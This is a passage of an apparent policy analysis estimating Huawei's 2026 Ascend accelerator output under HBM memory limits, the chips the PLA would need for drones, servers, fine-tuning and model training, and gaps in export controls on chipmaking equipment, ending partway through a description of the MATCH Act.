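CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, reports that Huawei had about 2 million dies from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C needs two, so Huawei had enough for 1 million chips. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which leaves about 750,000 finished chips. The calculation treats dies as the limit because CSIS thought Huawei probably had enough memory for them.

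Packaging yield can be as low as 75 percent even if each step usually succeeds. Judging by SemiAnalysis's figures, a 910C has two dies and eight HBM stacks. If a plant attaches each of those ten parts correctly 97 percent of the time, only 74 percent of the packages will work. At a 75 percent yield, the 250,000 failed packages in this example would waste 2 million HBM stacks, as many as SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in all of 2026. Packaging yields may have improved since early 2025, but Huawei also plans larger packages with more parts, which are harder to assemble.

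For 2026, memory is the tighter limit on accelerators that use HBM. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis calculated that China's advanced fabs could supply dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, while Chinese-made memory would be enough for about 300,000. The 5 million figure depends on a high estimate of SMIC's capacity, but even 20,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would provide dies for 1.9 million 910Cs if SMIC made nothing else.

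Beijing's requests in trade talks with Washington are consistent with this. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### What remains of the foreign stockpile

Most of the HBM in Huawei's chips so far has come from South Korea. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the United States planned to restrict HBM sales to China, but the controls didn't arrive until December, so Chinese buyers had months to prepare. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline.

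Thirteen million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if every package worked, but Huawei has already used many of them. The 910C has eight stacks and twice the memory of the older 910B, so a 910B presumably needs four. On that basis, the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 contain about 7.9 million stacks. If every package worked, the remaining 5.1 million would make about 640,000 more 910Cs. If a quarter of packages failed, in both past and future production, Huawei would have only 2.5 million stacks left, enough for about 240,000 working 910Cs.

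Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stock and the HBM smuggled in 2025 could support roughly 430,000 more 910Cs, which is near the middle of the range. The estimate could be too high if Cambricon or other designers received some of the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock during 2026.

### How much HBM China makes

CXMT had begun trial production of HBM3E by September 2026 and sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. There were two versions, a standard design and one with changes meant to improve yields. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to HBM3, the previous generation, according to one of Reuters' sources. It is also likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E.

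Newer estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield disagree. A Morgan Stanley note of 5 December put it at about 40 percent and dated the start of mass production to November, according to the South Korean news report *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). Two days earlier, Nomura had estimated about 25 percent after final testing. The banks may have measured yield at different stages, since some stacks that pass early tests fail later ones. Nomura's figure is more useful for estimating finished accelerators because Huawei needs stacks that have passed every test.

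People in the Chinese industry expect yields of 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. This is optimistic but not absurd, because Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly started at only 10 to 20 percent in 2024 and now reach about 70 percent. But better yields won't help much if CXMT has few stacking lines, and 장 reports that the opening of CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

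CXMT has enough ordinary memory wafer capacity to make HBM in volume. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that less than half of its capacity could yield tens of millions of HBM stacks. But CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its lines to HBM. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make the vias and stack the chips, so CXMT doesn't have to do all the work itself.

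Poor yields also make HBM costly for CXMT. At a 25 percent yield, it uses 32 memory dies for every good eight-layer stack, compared with about 11 at SK Hynix's yield. It could sell many of those dies as ordinary memory, and 2026 has been a record year for Chinese memory makers. CXMT is going ahead anyway, which suggests that its customers or the government want HBM badly enough to accept the waste.

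Huawei also sells memory under its own name. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* identifies two proprietary types for the Ascend 950 series, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source, and that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei is preparing to present a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

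Huawei's HBM design adds no supply until someone manufactures it. The manufacturer could be CXMT, XMC or a plant in Huawei's own network, and some of the dies could be foreign. If it is CXMT, an analyst who adds Huawei's HBM to CXMT's output would count the same stacks twice. Until someone takes a stack apart, it is safer to treat Huawei's memory as part of the Chinese total than to add it separately.

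### Smuggled memory

The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has reportedly asked some of these customers to find the memory themselves (cited in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). An integrator that builds servers for the PLA might face the same request unless officials gave it priority.

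The smugglers exploit American rules that classify a package by its processor. One of them runs a firm that designs processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies outside China attach HBM to these processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them over the border. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

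A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one 24-gigabyte stack, the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT would need four, costing about $16,000. Epoch AI assumes a whole 950DT sells for around $20,000. Smuggled memory at that price would leave little for the rest of the chip, though a military buyer with a small order might be willing to pay more.

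Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled HBM will support 80,000 950DTs in 2026 is very uncertain. As TechRadar pointed out, The Information's report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or failure rates.

### Accelerators that need no HBM

The main Ascend without HBM is the 950PR, which has 128 gigabytes of slower memory. In a purported photograph of the chip that Epoch AI examined, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends.

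The slower memory suits prefill, the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, because the processor can work on many tokens at once. It is a bigger handicap in the next stage, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. SemiAnalysis had dismissed phone-type and graphics memory as unsuitable for leading language models at large scale. Huawei addresses this limit by using the 950PR only for prefill, so an operator still needs some chips with HBM for the answer stage.

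The HBM shortage hardly affects inference chips small enough for a drone or a vehicle. Huawei's Ascend 310 and its Kirin phone processors use ordinary memory, which CXMT makes in quantity. A 300 mm wafer holds about 450 dies the size of a Kirin 9030, so a 70 percent yield would give more than 300 working chips. The same wafer, with 665 mm² dies and a 20 percent yield, would supply only eight 910Cs before packaging losses.

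### Checking the forecasts for 2026

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast that HBM would be the tighter limit in 2026. He thought China probably made processor dies in quite large quantities but would lack the memory to turn them all into accelerators. He expected China to acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected domestically made Ascends to provide about a quarter of this, equal to 80,000 B300s.

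Grunewald was right about the bottleneck. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers had struggled to get enough advanced memory to increase output. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to expand production. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, although the shortage of wafers at SMIC may also have contributed.

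His figure for Ascends may have been too low. On paper, a B300 has 6.75 times the performance of an Ascend 950, so 80,000 B300s would equal about 540,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends of all types, with computing power equal to that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The conversion is rough, and neither number is a count of actual shipments. Much of the gap could come from the 950PR, which lets Huawei use dies that would otherwise have waited for HBM.

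SemiAnalysis had also expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It seems to have underestimated what Huawei could do with slower memory. But its forecast of 2 million CXMT stacks now looks too high, because CXMT only began mass production of HBM3E in November.

The late start also casts doubt on part of Epoch AI's estimate, which includes 240,000 950DTs with memory from CXMT and XMC. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so it could reach 240,000 in 2026 only if its suppliers had stockpiled older HBM or if production rose very quickly. Both are unlikely, because Downing found that no Chinese maker had reached volume production.

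### A range for finished accelerators

The table gives estimates of Huawei's output in 2026, excluding phone processors and small inference chips. It also excludes accelerators from Cambricon and other designers, who compete with Huawei for much of the same memory.

| Estimate | With HBM | Without HBM | Total | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240,000 | 500,000 | 740,000 | A quarter of packages have always failed, so little foreign HBM is left. No Chinese or smuggled HBM arrives in time, and Huawei finishes two-thirds of the 950PRs it planned. |
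| Middle | 570,000 | 750,000 | 1.3 million | Epoch AI is right about the foreign stockpile and smuggling, but Huawei finishes only a quarter of the 950DTs expected to use Chinese HBM. |
| High | 960,000 | 750,000 | 1.7 million | Almost no packages have failed, so more foreign HBM is left. Chinese and smuggled HBM match Epoch AI's estimates. |

The low figure would mean that Huawei made slightly fewer accelerators than in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the launch of a chip designed to avoid the HBM shortage. The high figure requires several things to go well at once, and packaging without losses is the least likely of them.

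Output of accelerators with HBM could fall in 2027, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone. To replace 430,000 910Cs with the same number of 96-gigabyte 950DTs, Huawei would need about 2.3 million working HBM stacks if a quarter of packages still fail. CXMT could probably supply that many if its yields rise to 50 percent and the Shanghai plant opens soon. If either is delayed, Huawei will have to rely on smugglers or make more chips like the 950PR.

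## Estimating how many advanced chips military AI needs

Running and adapting AI models for the PLA probably takes a few percent of the accelerators China makes in a year. No public source counts the PLA's chips, so the estimate has to start from the hardware each task runs on and the number of places that do it. The share could be much higher if the PLA has a very large secret data centre or decides to train a leading model from scratch, work it appears to leave to civilian laboratories.

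### Drones and vehicles

The software that lets a drone recognise a target can be very small. A network that picks out ships or vehicles may have 50 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 50 megabytes, a tiny part of a phone's memory. Huawei's Ascend 310, a small inference chip from 2018, was made on a 12nm process, so onboard recognition doesn't need a 7nm-class fab. A newer chip uses less battery power for the same work, which matters in a small aircraft.

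Even putting a phone-class processor in every drone would take few wafers. At 300 good Kirin-sized chips per wafer, a million drones would need about 3,300 wafers, or five days of output for fabs that process 20,000 wafers a month.

Language models are much harder to fit on board, and Chinese military authors disagree about how feasible it is. Cheung and Lau cite a paper in a Chinese aerospace journal claiming that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4. Another paper, from NUDT, claims that DeepSeek matches the accuracy of GPT-4-class systems while using roughly 40 percent less energy in training.

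Neither claim is strong evidence about drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and using less energy to train a model doesn't make the finished model smaller. The full version of R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, needs 16 data-centre chips, which no small drone could carry or power. The first claim is plausible only for much smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs less than 5 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can run on a good phone processor.

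Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy similarly considered R1 too big for small autonomous platforms. They preferred V3, describing it as more compact, but warned that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so the researchers may have had a cut-down version in mind. Defence research institutes also found in their evaluations that response times fluctuated, results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and the tests used too few samples to support firm conclusions.

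A language model can still direct drones from the ground. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The model would most likely run on a server at a headquarters or in a command vehicle, so a system like this would add to the demand for servers.

### Local servers that run language models

A site that wants its own copy of R1 needs enough memory to hold the model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and engineers often store each in one byte. The calculation has four steps:

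- 671 billion parameters × 1 byte = 671 GB
- 671 GB × 1.3 ≈ 870 GB, with 30 percent added for working memory
- 870 GB ÷ 64 GB per Ascend 910B ≈ 13.6, so 14 chips
- 14 chips ÷ 8 chips per server, rounded up = 2 servers, or 16 chips

Most of the working memory holds a cache of the model's calculations on the text so far. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users, so 30 percent is only a rough allowance.

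Published instructions for Ascend hardware lead to the same answer. *DeepSeek-R1*, a guide for vLLM, which is open-source software for running language models, requires two servers with eight 64 GB chips each. Its sample settings let those 16 chips handle 64 requests at once, probably enough for several hundred people who use the model occasionally. A guide from ctyun, China Telecom's cloud service, also gives a minimum of two servers, or four if the operator stores each parameter in two bytes.

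The method also works for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its 284 billion parameters need six chips and therefore one server, as vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* confirms. The method's estimate is slightly too low for the larger V4-Pro. That model's files take up about 865 GB, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. With the 30 percent allowance, they would fit on three servers, but vLLM's guide for Ascend hardware, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, requires four, possibly because the software divides a model most easily among 8, 16 or 32 chips.

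Running R1 at a thousand sites would take 16,000 chips. The number of sites is an assumption, because no public source gives the number the PLA would want to equip with a large model, and several sites could share one installation over a network. The next table shows how the total changes with the number of sites, the model and the stock of spares. It compares each total with the middle estimates for 2026, which are 1.3 million finished Ascends, 570,000 of them with HBM.

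| Sites | Model | Spares | Chips needed | Share of all Ascends | Share of Ascends with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | V4-Flash | None | 8,000 | 0.6 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 1,000 | R1 | None | 16,000 | 1.2 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 1,000 | R1 | 25 percent | 20,000 | 1.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 1,000 | V4-Pro | 25 percent | 40,000 | 3.1 percent | 7.0 percent |
| 5,000 | R1 | 25 percent | 100,000 | 7.7 percent | 18 percent |
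| 5,000 | V4-Pro | 50 percent | 240,000 | 18 percent | 42 percent |

The last column matters because the 950PR, the main Ascend chip without HBM, generates answers slowly. In the low estimate for 2026, Huawei finishes only 240,000 chips with HBM, and meeting the need in the last row would take all of them.

The shares are probably too high for two reasons. The PLA would not install every server in one year, and if each lasted five years, the yearly need would be a fifth of the figure shown. The table also counts 910Bs, but Huawei's current chips have more memory. A 910C has twice as much, so eight of them can replace 16 910Bs, and V4-Flash runs on four of the new 950DTs.

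Heavy use would require more chips. SGLang's *DeepSeek-R1*, a guide to similar software, recommends 32 cards of the 910C generation for serving many people at once with the one-byte version. Each user then gets about 20 tokens a second. That is twice vLLM's minimum number of chips if "card" means a single die, or four times if it means a whole 910C. If all thousand sites were that busy, they would need the equivalent of 32,000 to 64,000 910Bs, or at most 5 percent of a year's output.

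Making the 16,000 chips in the basic example would use little of SMIC's capacity. Each 910B has one large die. If the yield were 20 percent and a quarter of packages failed, SMIC would have to process about 1,300 wafers, or two days of output at 20,000 wafers a month.

In practice, these servers need chips from a 7nm-class fab. An older process could make a chip that holds part of a large model in memory, but the chip would calculate more slowly and use more electricity. Sites with modest needs could use a smaller model. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 42 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single 910B.

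Real requests can far exceed the memory minimum. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 wanted to use a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, according to McFaul and Bresnick. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so five would hold both models even at two bytes per parameter. The laboratory may have planned to retrain the models or run other calculations alongside them.

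### Fine-tuning on secret data

A civilian model contains little information about classified equipment or procedures, but a military unit can fine-tune it by training it a little further on the unit's own data. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer must also store how each parameter should change. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 4.5 terabytes for V4-Flash.

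The Shenzhen project that adapted DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend chips gives a good idea of how much hardware fine-tuning needs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute fine-tuned every parameter of V4-Flash on eight servers with a total of 128 processors, each with 64 GB of memory. The institute evidently counted the two dies in each 910C separately, so it used 64 complete chips. One run completed 800 steps without a failure and processed at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had trained the model on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

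The subject was operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and allocating scarce resources, which is close to military logistics. After further training on documents and worked problems, V4-Flash's average score rose from 60.5 to 71.8 percent, above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. Training on 50,000 examples gave worse results on one test than training on 10,000, and the team did better by cleaning the smaller set. A military unit might therefore find it harder to prepare good secret data than to get chips.

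Software could also be an obstacle. With publicly available settings, the larger V4-Pro used only 11.7 percent of the Ascend cluster's theoretical computing capacity. The team raised this to 34.2 percent by rewriting many of the routines that run on the chips. A military laboratory without comparable engineers would need about three times as long to do the same work.

The PLA may have to own its fine-tuning clusters, since it could hardly send classified documents to a shared civilian one. Fine-tuning also requires 7nm-class chips, but many units can take turns using one cluster. Twenty clusters the size of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 would contain 7,680 Ascend 910Cs, or 0.6 percent of the middle estimate.

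### Scientific and weapons simulation

Simulating airflow, radar reflections or a nuclear explosion often needs high numerical precision, so general-purpose processors and Nvidia's accelerators suit this work better than Ascend chips. PLA units working on nuclear-explosion simulation and war games were among those seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

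The documented requests are small. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, with access to Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so 10 million core hours is about 1,140 cores running for a year. Nine servers with 128 cores each could supply that. A year later another request was for a single server with Nvidia H20s, to run a simulation that McFaul and Bresnick think could help model weapons.

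Simulations can run on older chips if the operator accepts a bigger machine and a higher electricity bill. China's Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018, used Chinese processors reportedly made at 28nm. Chips from a 7nm-class fab would make simulations cheaper and faster, but the PLA could run them without such chips.

### Training a leading model from scratch

Training from scratch takes by far the most computing. A standard estimate of the number of operations is

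operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that the average Ascend in 2026 has about 0.59 times the computing power of an H100, which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 34 percent utilisation that the Shenzhen team reached, one average Ascend would need 560,000 days to do the work, so about 6,200 could finish it in three months.

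That number covers one successful run. Developers also run many experiments and restart failed attempts, and keeping thousands of Ascends working together for months is harder than fine-tuning on one cluster. If all this took ten times as many chips, the project would need 62,000, or nearly 5 percent of a year's output. The multiplier is a guess, but the PLA could probably get enough chips for one such project if Beijing wanted it to.

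The PLA has little reason to develop its own models while it can use civilian ones. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. They found PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others, and report that many of these models, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips.

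So the PLA depends on advanced fabs for the chips that run its models and, indirectly, for the chips that civilian laboratories use to train them. Most of those training chips have so far come from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so the PLA could have downloaded DeepSeek's models even if SMIC had never made an AI chip.

This second kind of dependence may now be shifting to the restricted chipmakers. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on the Ascend 950, and McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu is training language models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also committed to using more domestic chips for inference, which would free more of their Nvidia chips for training.

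### Why a shortage might miss the military

A thousand R1 sites with spares and twenty fine-tuning clusters would need about 28,000 chips, or 2 percent of the middle estimate for 2026. If the military also trained its own leading model, the total would rise to about 90,000, or 7 percent. The largest known award, for NUDT's cluster of perhaps 3,800 accelerators, is consistent with a need in the tens of thousands. Smaller orders are easier to miss, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that restricted Nvidia processors are often part of large orders covering many products and vendors.

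If military need is this small and Beijing meets it first, a general shortage will hurt civilian users long before it hurts the PLA. If the PLA wants 30,000 of 1.3 million chips and output falls by half, the PLA still gets its 30,000, while everyone else's supply drops from 1.27 million to 620,000. Output would have to fall by almost 98 percent before the PLA got fewer chips than it wanted.

A general shortage already exists, as Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, but it is less certain that the PLA has priority. The reported government intervention gives Huawei priority at SMIC, but no published rule gives military buyers priority at Huawei. If Huawei cut every order by the same proportion, the PLA would get only 15,000 chips in the example. The failed military tenders that WireScreen found are weak evidence against military priority, because they were for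 American chips, which Beijing can't allocate. Still, it would be surprising if officials who intervene on Huawei's behalf let the armed forces go without such a small number of chips.

### How military need could outgrow the estimate

Drone swarms would add little to demand for accelerators, but they could use many wafers. Ten million drones a year, each with a Kirin-sized processor, would take about 33,000 wafers, or 14 percent of the yearly output of fabs that process 20,000 wafers a month. The real share would be lower, because many small drones can use chips from older processes. Public requests are a poor guide to how many drones the PLA plans to buy. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study.

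Secret data centres are a bigger risk to the estimate. One with 100,000 accelerators would take 8 percent of the year's Ascends, or 18 percent of those with HBM. Huawei has presented a design that links a million processors, and one such system would use more than three-quarters of the middle estimate. At that scale the PLA would compete directly with China's civilian AI companies, and giving it priority would badly set them back. Nothing in the public requests suggests a project this large, but they exclude classified work.

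If a war destroyed half of a thousand R1 installations, replacing them would take 8,000 chips, less than 1 percent of a year's output. Getting those chips quickly would be harder, since an Ascend takes about eight months to make and an enemy might cut off the fabs' imported parts or electricity. The PLA would have to rely on spares or take chips from civilian data centres. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, by SemiAnalysis's count, so taking 1 percent of them would more than cover the loss. These chips would already be in the country, though moving the servers and connecting them securely would take time.

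The priority argument is weakest when the PLA relies on models built by civilian laboratories. Officials can reserve chips for the PLA, but if the shortage delays DeepSeek's next model, the PLA has to wait for it too. McFaul and Bresnick argue in favour of export controls that slowing China's civilian laboratories will ultimately slow the military's adoption of advanced AI.

The delay might be modest. A laboratory with half as many chips could spend six months on a training run that would otherwise take three, or train a smaller model. In its report on V4, DeepSeek judged that its best model was about three to six months behind the leading American ones in reasoning, so another three months would be a noticeable loss. Better software can make up for some of that loss. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27 percent as much computation per token as the earlier V3.2, and a tenth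 of the cache memory.

How much the delay would matter depends on the task. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Existing models handle the language tasks well, so waiting a few months for a better one would do that unit little harm. In March a unit in Anhui had requested a cyber training system in which DeepSeek and other large models would help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Attackers and defenders compete directly in cyber operations, so a unit whose model is several months older than its opponent's may miss weaknesses the opponent can find.

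## Restricting chipmaking equipment, parts and service

China's advanced fabs run largely on imported machines, so the United States and its allies could try to limit the PLA's chip supply at the factory, without having to trace where finished servers go. A ban on selling machines limits how many production lines China can add, while a ban on parts and repairs gradually reduces what its existing lines can produce. The ban on parts and repairs is the greater threat to military supply, because SMIC's existing lines can fill a large military order in a few days. The Dutch and Japanese governments have not imposed such a ban.

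In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* that China's AI progress "still depends on Western supply". The committee found that China could not have a competitive AI industry without four imports: chipmaking equipment, American chips rented through foreign clouds, high-bandwidth memory, and capabilities copied from American models.

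There is strong evidence that China relies on foreign chipmaking equipment. In 2024 it spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers such as Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. But the Committee was arguing for new export laws, and it understated what China can do. It wrote that SMIC had yet to make advanced logic chips at production volume, which is hard to reconcile with the phone and Ascend processors already on sale. The PLA also needs far fewer chips than a competitive AI industry does, so China could supply its military even if it couldn't make enough chips for such an industry.

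### Which machines China can replace

China depends on imports more for lithography than for any other kind of chipmaking equipment. ASML makes most of the world's immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest. Chinese buyers stocked up while they could, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

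Chinese companies have begun to make their own immersion lithography machines. *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (DIGITIMES, 2026) cites July reports that one had entered mass production, but *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards limited commercial deployment, which is probably more accurate. Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their tools, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The flagship Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. Unless Chinese toolmakers can make equivalent lenses, the supply of diverted or second-hand ones will limit how many of these machines they can build.

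Etching machines cut the printed pattern into the wafer, and deposition machines add thin films of material. A fab that relies on multipatterning uses both more often. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials lead these markets, and their main Chinese rivals are AMEC, Naura and Piotech. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require. They might process fewer wafers an hour, and China would struggle to build enough of them to replace a whole fleet at once.

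The House Select Committee on the CCP rates Chinese suppliers lower, reporting that they lag in most of the equipment needed for frontier chipmaking. Both judgements can be right if "frontier" means what TSMC makes today, since SMIC's 7nm-class chips are several generations behind that and easier to make. Both are more favourable to China than the estimate industry experts gave CSIS in 2023.

Between steps, inspection machines measure the patterns and look for defects. KLA is the leading maker, and Skyverse is one of its Chinese competitors. There is little public evidence of how good the Chinese machines are. A fab with poor inspection can keep running, but it finds faults late and throws away more wafers, so weak machines would lower its yield.

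| Machine | Foreign leaders | What China can still buy | Chinese substitutes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Nothing | A prototype, with no known working chips |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Some less precise models, for fabs that make older chips | Early production, partly dependent on foreign lenses |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Many tools, for fabs that make older chips | Close to good enough for 7nm-class chips, but slower and too few |
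| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Many tools, for fabs that make older chips | Much the same as etching |
| Inspection | KLA | Many tools, for fabs that make older chips | Available, but probably well behind |

EUV lithography machines are the chipmaking equipment China is furthest from replacing with its own. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

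The main news since then is a prototype light source that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, exhibited in October 2026. It has an output of 15 watts and 90 percent domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines for mass production, at roughly 125 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt source would expose seven or eight wafers an hour. Langdao Silex expects mass production in three to five years, according to Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying the South China Morning Post. That would be between 2029 and 2031, and a light source is only one part of the machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also judged in October 2026 that China was still well behind ASML.

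Military use of EUV could begin before the technology makes commercial sense, because a government that wanted a few hundred wafers a month for military use might accept a machine that exposes eight wafers an hour, which a commercial fab would reject. However, the PLA has no pressing need for EUV because SMIC's DUV lines can already make the chips that the PLA's servers use.

### What the three governments control, and what they leave open

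American export rules depend on both the equipment and its destination. For the most capable tools, the Commerce Department requires a licence for any destination in China. For a much wider range of goods, it restricts only sales to fabs that make advanced chips or belong to certain companies. American toolmakers also may not service machines in advanced fabs. According to ChinaTalk, Washington has not substantively updated these rules since December 2024, although it has since sent orders about particular plants.

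Besides blocking EUV sales, the Dutch government requires licences for immersion machines. This requirement began with the more precise models in 2023 and was extended to two older ones, the 1970i and 1980i, in September 2024. Japan has required licences since July 2023 for 23 types of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition and inspection. Both governments can still approve sales, and fabs that make older chips can still buy a great deal from both countries.

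The largest gap comes from treating fabs that make older chips differently from those that make advanced ones. A Chinese company can order a machine for an older-chip plant and then move it to an advanced one, or convert the plant to make advanced chips. American inspectors would find it hard to catch either. According to a House letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, they need Chinese permission to visit, may wait weeks or months for it, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel.

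Restrictions can come late, as they did for Huali, a subsidiary of Hua Hong. When the Committee published its report, Huali was preparing a 7nm line at a Shanghai fab that was not on the Entity List and had not been restricted by American allies. The Commerce Department's April order to American suppliers didn't by itself stop Dutch or Japanese ones. Huali still planned to start 7nm production by the end of the year, which suggests it already had most of the machines it needed.

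Parts are another gap in the restrictions. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from outside engineers. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites this as evidence that fabs could sustain 7nm production without buying any newly restricted machine. The upgrades also make sales of the less precise models matter more than one would expect from their specifications.

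Dutch and Japanese companies can still service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, including models they can no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. ChinaTalk considers this a major gap in the controls because the three big American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same work.

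Finally, Chinese toolmakers buy foreign components. A ban on complete machines achieves little in the long run if AMEC or a lithography start-up can import the lenses, lasers and valves to build its own. The Zeiss lenses suggest that existing restrictions on such parts are either evaded or too narrow.

### The MATCH Act

The main bill meant to close these gaps is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170. It has 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill. Ricketts called the current rules a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing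 evades with front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act* (2026). The committee also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act that day, which would reward people who report export-control violations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The rewards could help uncover diverted machines, because engineers working in a fab see things that escorted inspectors don't.

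The original text, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sets out a sequence:

- Within 60 days of enactment, American agencies list the machines that China can't make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and the facilities that deserve tighter treatment.
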